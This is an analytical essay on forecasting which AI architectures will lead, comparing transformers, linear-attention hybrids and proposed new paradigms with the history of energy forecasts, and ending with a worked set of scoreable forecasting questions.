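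The leading closed models are also hard to classify because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their layer designs. OpenAI called GPT-4 a transformer in 2023, and its open model gpt-oss mixes full attention with sliding-window attention, but neither shows what its best models use now.

Moonshot's own results show how much this matters. Its Kimi model card compares K3 with four closed models and one other open one on 35 benchmarks that do not test vision. K3 has the best score on 11, and closed models have the best score on the other 24. If those closed models are ordinary transformers, Frankle wins on this table whether or not K3 counts. If they are hybrids too, the winner depends entirely on what "Transformer-like" means. (Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.)

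### Who expects another paradigm

The best-known critics of language models want a larger change than hybrids. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, predicted in January 2025 that within three to five years nobody sensible would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. This forecast can be scored by 2030. LeCun favours world models that learn from video and other sensory data and predict an abstract description of what comes next, not every detail.

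Some of LeCun's supporting claims have already failed. In 2022 he argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far more powerful model trained on text would never learn it. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. He also argued that errors must accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 10,000-token answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being right. But models can notice and correct their mistakes, so errors are not independent or final. Kimi K3 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of long command-line tasks. These results show that two of the reasons for ruling out language models were wrong, but not that language models are the best route to general intelligence.

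Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. In September 2025 he called language models a dead end, arguing that they imitate people and have no goals in the world, whereas animals learn continually from experience. His criticism about imitation and goals is less true than it was. MiniMax, for example, trains its models by having them attempt software repairs and checking whether the repaired program passes its tests. His point about continual learning is stronger, because a typical model's parameters stay fixed once customers are using it.

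Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, expects a future paradigm with a fairly simple core algorithm. The brain learns from far less data than a language model, which suggests that a better method exists. But this doesn't show how soon researchers will find it, and the forecasters who backed brain emulation also reasoned from the fact that the brain works.

Others expect the present paradigm to keep changing through additions. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued that more computing power, better algorithms and better tools could produce AGI by about 2027. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, transformers gain a form of internal memory rather than being replaced. The companies seem to be hedging. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, betting that someone will find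 an architecture that is as big an improvement as the transformer was. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, in June 2026 to look for new architectures and to keep improving the old one, according to a report by Long Yue for Wallstreetcn (2026).

Many people take the need for a new paradigm as a reason to expect a long wait. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which assumes that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its usual form, if a paradigm has led for a years, the chance that it leads for at least t more is:

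a ÷ (a + t)

Language models based on transformers are nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Deep learning is sixteen years old by Alexander's dating, which gives a 25% chance of an advance comparable to deep learning within about five years. Alexander adds that the next paradigm could spread quickly because AI companies already own the computers to train it at full size.

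The rule is a reasonable way to admit ignorance, but it gives a very wide range of dates. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, the rule would have given an even chance of a breakthrough by 1985 and a 21% chance of no breakthrough until 2010 or later. The hybrids also suggest that adoption takes time even when the computers exist. The first Mamba paper appeared in December 2023, and NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter hybrid came out two and a half years later.

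### What surveys have asked

Surveys of researchers have asked about scaling and dates more often than about architectures. In mid-2022, months before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, using resources that could exist this century, would solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents greatly overestimated this share, guessing 47%. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw clearly on specific findings from linguistics or cognitive science. None of the hybrid designs described here obviously draws on such findings.

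In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This isn't clearly a forecast that language models will fail, though many people cite it as one, because the wording leaves unclear whether "current approaches" include training models to reason at length before answering, which became common only in late 2024. A respondent who expected a transformer with a better memory to reach AGI could have answered the same way as LeCun.

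In the largest survey, in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They did not ask about methods. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Such a large shift in one year suggests that the researchers were reacting to recent products and that their dates should carry wide margins of error.

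## What carries over from energy to AI architectures

The record of energy forecasts suggests five lessons for forecasting AI architectures. Each lesson carries over only if the reason behind it also holds for AI.

### Theoretical ceilings

Many experts expected breeders or fusion to win eventually because their fuel would last far longer, but fuel was a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. A technology that raises a limit has an advantage only if that limit is already costing users money.

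AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, is an extreme example of a high ceiling in AI. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent can do better on average across all computable environments, weighted in the same way. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, and the known approximations are impractical. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a recipe for building a modern engine.

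The same theory lends some support to current language models, because training a large model to predict text can count as a crude approximation of AIXI's predictor. The paper calls such arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They also don't help much with ranking architectures, since one could claim the same ceiling for a hybrid or a diffusion model.

Practical limits are more informative. In a standard transformer layer, the share of computation that goes on comparing tokens is roughly:

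m ÷ (m + 6d)

Here m is the average number of tokens each token is compared with, and d is the number of values the model uses to describe a token. If d is 8,192, the comparisons take 1% of the computation for a 1,000-token text, where m is about 500. They take about 50% at 100,000 tokens and 91% at a million. An architecture that eliminated the computation for comparisons would therefore save most of the total on a million tokens but almost none on a short question, much as free uranium would have saved a factory very little.

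The lesson also applies to AI architectures, but it can lead to a different conclusion. Breeder supporters expected uranium to become expensive, but it mostly didn't. Supporters of linear attention needed demand for much longer texts, which coding agents have created.

Proofs that a design cannot do something need similar care, because engineers may be able to overcome the limit with a small addition. Adding a second layer overcame the limit of the single-layer perceptron, and adding a few full-attention layers lets a hybrid model look up details that its fixed-size memory would lose.

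### Cheap trials and expensive ones

Solar panels improved quickly partly because manufacturers could test changes on small, cheap units. AI development is similar when researchers train dozens of small models and compare them. It is more like building a reactor when a company commits to one design for its largest training run. Whether the small trials help with that run depends on how well their results predict the performance of large models.

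*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the last big change of architecture. The study trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gave a factor of about 77. A forecast based on the smallest trials would have correctly favored the transformer but underestimated its advantage about tenfold.

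With another pair of designs, a laboratory that ran only small trials could choose the wrong one. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the old one in a small trial, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The new design would match the old one at ten times the trial's computation and be four times as efficient at a thousand times.

Small trials worked better for minor changes. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017, the transformer lost about the same amount of efficiency at every size they tested. Testing changes one at a time could still mislead. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the combined advantage at that scale was 7.9-fold.

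The study is limited because its LSTM had a single layer and lacked later refinements, and because the factor of 77 comes from extending a fitted curve. But MiniMax also discovered only at a larger scale that its first hybrid was weak at reasoning. American utilities made a similar jump in scale when they ordered reactors several times bigger than any in operation. A forecaster should therefore check how large the models were in the biggest fair comparison, and trust the result less the further the next model exceeds that size.

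Frequent trials also may not produce the largest gains. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency over the LSTM by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended too little data in 2020, partly because they worked from small models. Solar panels became cheaper through many improvements, none of which dominated. If AI depends more on rare, large improvements, a steady record of small ones is weak evidence about when the next architecture will arrive.

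### The hardware lottery

Light-water reactors got their lead from their use in submarines, and Arthur's model shows how such a lead can become permanent. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for a similar effect in computing, where a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before the networks succeeded, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that neural networks require. Many of the specialized machines of the 1980s, including those of Japan's fifth-generation project, were designed for logic programming instead. Researchers later turned to graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a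 network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

According to Hooker, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made commercial sense only if it would be used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrated on models that people already used. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs.

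The transformer fits GPUs unusually well because most of its computation is large, regular matrix multiplications. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this fit attracted more experiments, better tools and more money, until the transformer's success could look inevitable. The paper does not claim that rival architectures were better.

Some engineers are now designing hardware specifically for attention. *H-FA* (2025) describes an accelerator based on FlashAttention, a method of computing attention with less traffic to and from memory. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reviews a design that stores keys and values in the same memory cells that multiply them. Compared with GPUs, the design could use up to 10,000 times less energy and respond up to 100 times faster. If such chips reach the market, much of linear attention's efficiency advantage could disappear. *Beyond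 Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, even if it would be better in the long run.

Some evidence also suggests that the lock-in is fairly weak. Attention itself fits the chips imperfectly. *LENS* (2026) points out that softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, is not a matrix multiplication, so designers must give it separate circuits or fit it onto existing ones. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that GPUs remain the default because programmers can add new kinds of attention without changing the chip. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence what chip makers build by writing software for new hardware before it is widely available.

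Linear attention can use the same matrix circuits, and NVIDIA's hybrids already generate text faster than comparable transformers on its GPUs. However, *UniFormer* (2025) notes that designs with many different operations often spread work unevenly across a chip and add delays for scheduling and communication.

Today's hardware therefore seems to entrench matrix multiplication more than attention. It is a serious obstacle to a method that needs irregular, brain-like computation, but a much smaller one to a hybrid. The hardware also has a shorter life than a reactor. By Hooker's figures, a chip that a company starts designing now would go on sale around 2029 and have to stay useful until at least 2032. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have won on different hardware, and the same difficulty applies to Cowan's argument about light-water reactors.

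### Old ideas in new forms

Solar energy succeeded through panels, although most of its early supporters had hoped for more from collectors and steam plants. AI has similar examples. Neural networks date from the 1950s. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks for about three years before the transformer dropped the recurrence, and hybrids have now brought back a fixed-size running summary. The next winner may well be something that AI companies have already tried. In the essay on new paradigms, Astral Codex Ten suggests that these companies already have various proposals and will test them seriously if language models stop improving.

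However, most losing technologies also relied on known principles. In 1972, the NSF/NASA group rated orbiting power stations and seawater plants as highly as wind turbines, but neither became significant. A forecaster can use this lesson to avoid giving neglected designs zero probability, but not to choose among them.

Forecasters should also word their questions to allow for hybrid designs. Asking in 2022 whether attention or recurrence would win excluded models that used both.

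### Capability trends and architecture forecasts

The Paley Commission accurately predicted America's 1975 energy use without including nuclear power. AI forecasters may likewise find it easier to predict what the best models can do than how they work. *From AGI to ASI* considers four routes to more capable AI and says that forecasters can fit a model to past data for only one of them, continued scaling, which means more computation, more data and larger models. It calls paradigm shifts highly unpredictable.

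Astral Codex Ten argues that trends in language models may predict progress even if language models fail. Companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while more computation still improves results under the old one. When it stops helping, they will look for a replacement, and progress will continue from about where it left off.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a period in which one paradigm kept working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* primarily covers large language models released between 2022 and October 2025, so its trends cannot show what would happen after a switch to another paradigm.

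The trend also depends on spending. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, and suggest this growth may explain much of what looked like steady progress in algorithms. Five more years at that rate would multiply budgets by almost 1,200. *From AGI to ASI* notes that developers may also run short of high-quality text later this decade. Energy forecasters relied on much slower growth in electricity use, and that trend broke in the 1970s. Extrapolating AI capability for two or three years is reasonable, but the energy record gives little support for doing so over twenty.

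### Designs that people can copy, replace and combine

A company can copy a trained model at almost no cost, whereas the hundredth reactor still needs concrete, steel and workers. This makes Wright's law hard to apply, because a model has no obvious unit of production to count. Easy copying also weakens an early leader's advantage, since rivals can copy a published design without buying anything. Running a model still takes chips and electricity, so it makes more sense to forecast the cost of each answer than the cost of each copy.

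AI companies can also change architectures quickly. MiniMax went from a linear-attention hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention in 16 months. A reactor takes years to build, and its owner is then committed to the design for decades. An AI company that chooses the wrong architecture loses a training run and some months, which may be enough to lose customers but doesn't commit the whole industry to that choice.

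The third difference is that one model can combine rival architectures. Engineers routinely mix three parts linear attention with one part full attention, but they can't mix gas and water cooling that way in a reactor core. A hybrid model is more like an electricity grid, which can combine solar panels, reactors and batteries. As with a grid, it is often better to ask what share each component supplies.

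### AI that helps with AI research

AI now does part of the work of developing AI, but how much this speeds up progress is disputed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

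But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping researchers to design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and fix errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

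Both accounts can be true. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project still takes 73% as long, because the experiments and decisions have not sped up. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and the head of a laboratory has reasons to emphasise its progress. Google's release of four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks is weak evidence of faster research, because they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

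Other evidence is similarly mixed. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, but that a gap remains between current AI and a system that could design its own successor. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect rapid acceleration, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

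The nearest parallel in energy is the breeder, whose fuel supply grew more slowly than the reactor alone would have allowed because cooling and reprocessing the plutonium took time. In AI research, the slow steps include doing large training runs and choosing which ideas to test.

Faster research would not necessarily favour a new architecture. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the company Discovery Loop plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own architectures. But the same kind of system could also improve transformers. It could also write the specialized software that an unfamiliar design lacks, which would make the hardware lottery less important. Faster research is therefore a reason to allow for an earlier change of architecture, but not to be more confident about which one will replace the transformer.

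### How much four cases can show

Four energy technologies are a small sample, and everyone who studies them already knows which ones succeeded. If a worthless rule has an even chance of fitting each case, it will fit all four one time in sixteen. Someone who tries ten such rules has a 48% chance of finding at least one that fits all four. The cases also overlap, since breeders are a kind of fission reactor and the same overestimates of electricity demand affected the forecasts for both.

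Other historical examples would suggest different lessons. Experts look too cautious if the example is the Wright brothers' aeroplane and too hopeful if it is flying cars. One response is to reason from how an architecture works instead of from historical analogies. For instance, the calculation of how much computation attention needs at different sequence lengths doesn't depend on the history of breeder reactors.

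A larger sample also helps. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies, and they can use the price histories of two technologies to estimate the probability that one will undercut the other by a given date. Doing the same for architectures would require yearly figures for the computation each one took to reach a fixed score. Companies do not publish these figures for their best models, and the LSTM experiments suggest that the answer would depend on model size.

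### Splitting up "Will transformers win?"

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to know whether transformers will still be winning at the end of 2029. The forecaster first chooses a benchmark index, then replaces the single question with six that a judge could settle. The probabilities only illustrate the method.

| Question for 31 December 2029 | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| A. Does the best-scoring model with a public design have any layers that look up individual earlier tokens, using full, sparse or sliding-window attention? | 92% |
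| B. If so, are they more than half of the layers that combine information across tokens? | 45% |
| C. Does that model write mainly from left to right, instead of revising many positions at once? | 88% |
| D. Do its parameters keep changing as it learns from use? | 25% |
| E. Is it also the best-scoring model overall, including those with secret designs? | 30% |
| F. Is the best overall score at least as high as the 2024–2026 trend implies? | 55% |

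Question A gets a high probability because even the leading hybrids keep some full attention. B's probability is close to even because several companies have chosen three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, while MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer. D tests Sutton's criticism that language models do not learn continually. E shows how far the answers apply to the secret models that may be leading, and F is about capability and does not mention architecture.

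The first two answers give probabilities for three outcomes. There is a 41% chance (0.92 × 0.45) that most of the model's layers are attention layers, a 51% chance that some but not most are, and an 8% chance that none are. The same forecaster could therefore answer "Will transformers win?" with 41% or 92%, depending on whether a hybrid with mostly linear layers counts. A chip designer deciding how much space to give attention circuits would care most about B, while someone planning for the effects of more capable AI might need only F.

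The forecaster can score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the best public design in 2029 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and linear attention in the rest. The forecaster scores 0.006 on A and 0.20 on B. Someone who had given transformers an 80% chance would score 0.04 if the judge called the hybrid a transformer and 0.64 if not, a difference due only to the definition of "transformer".
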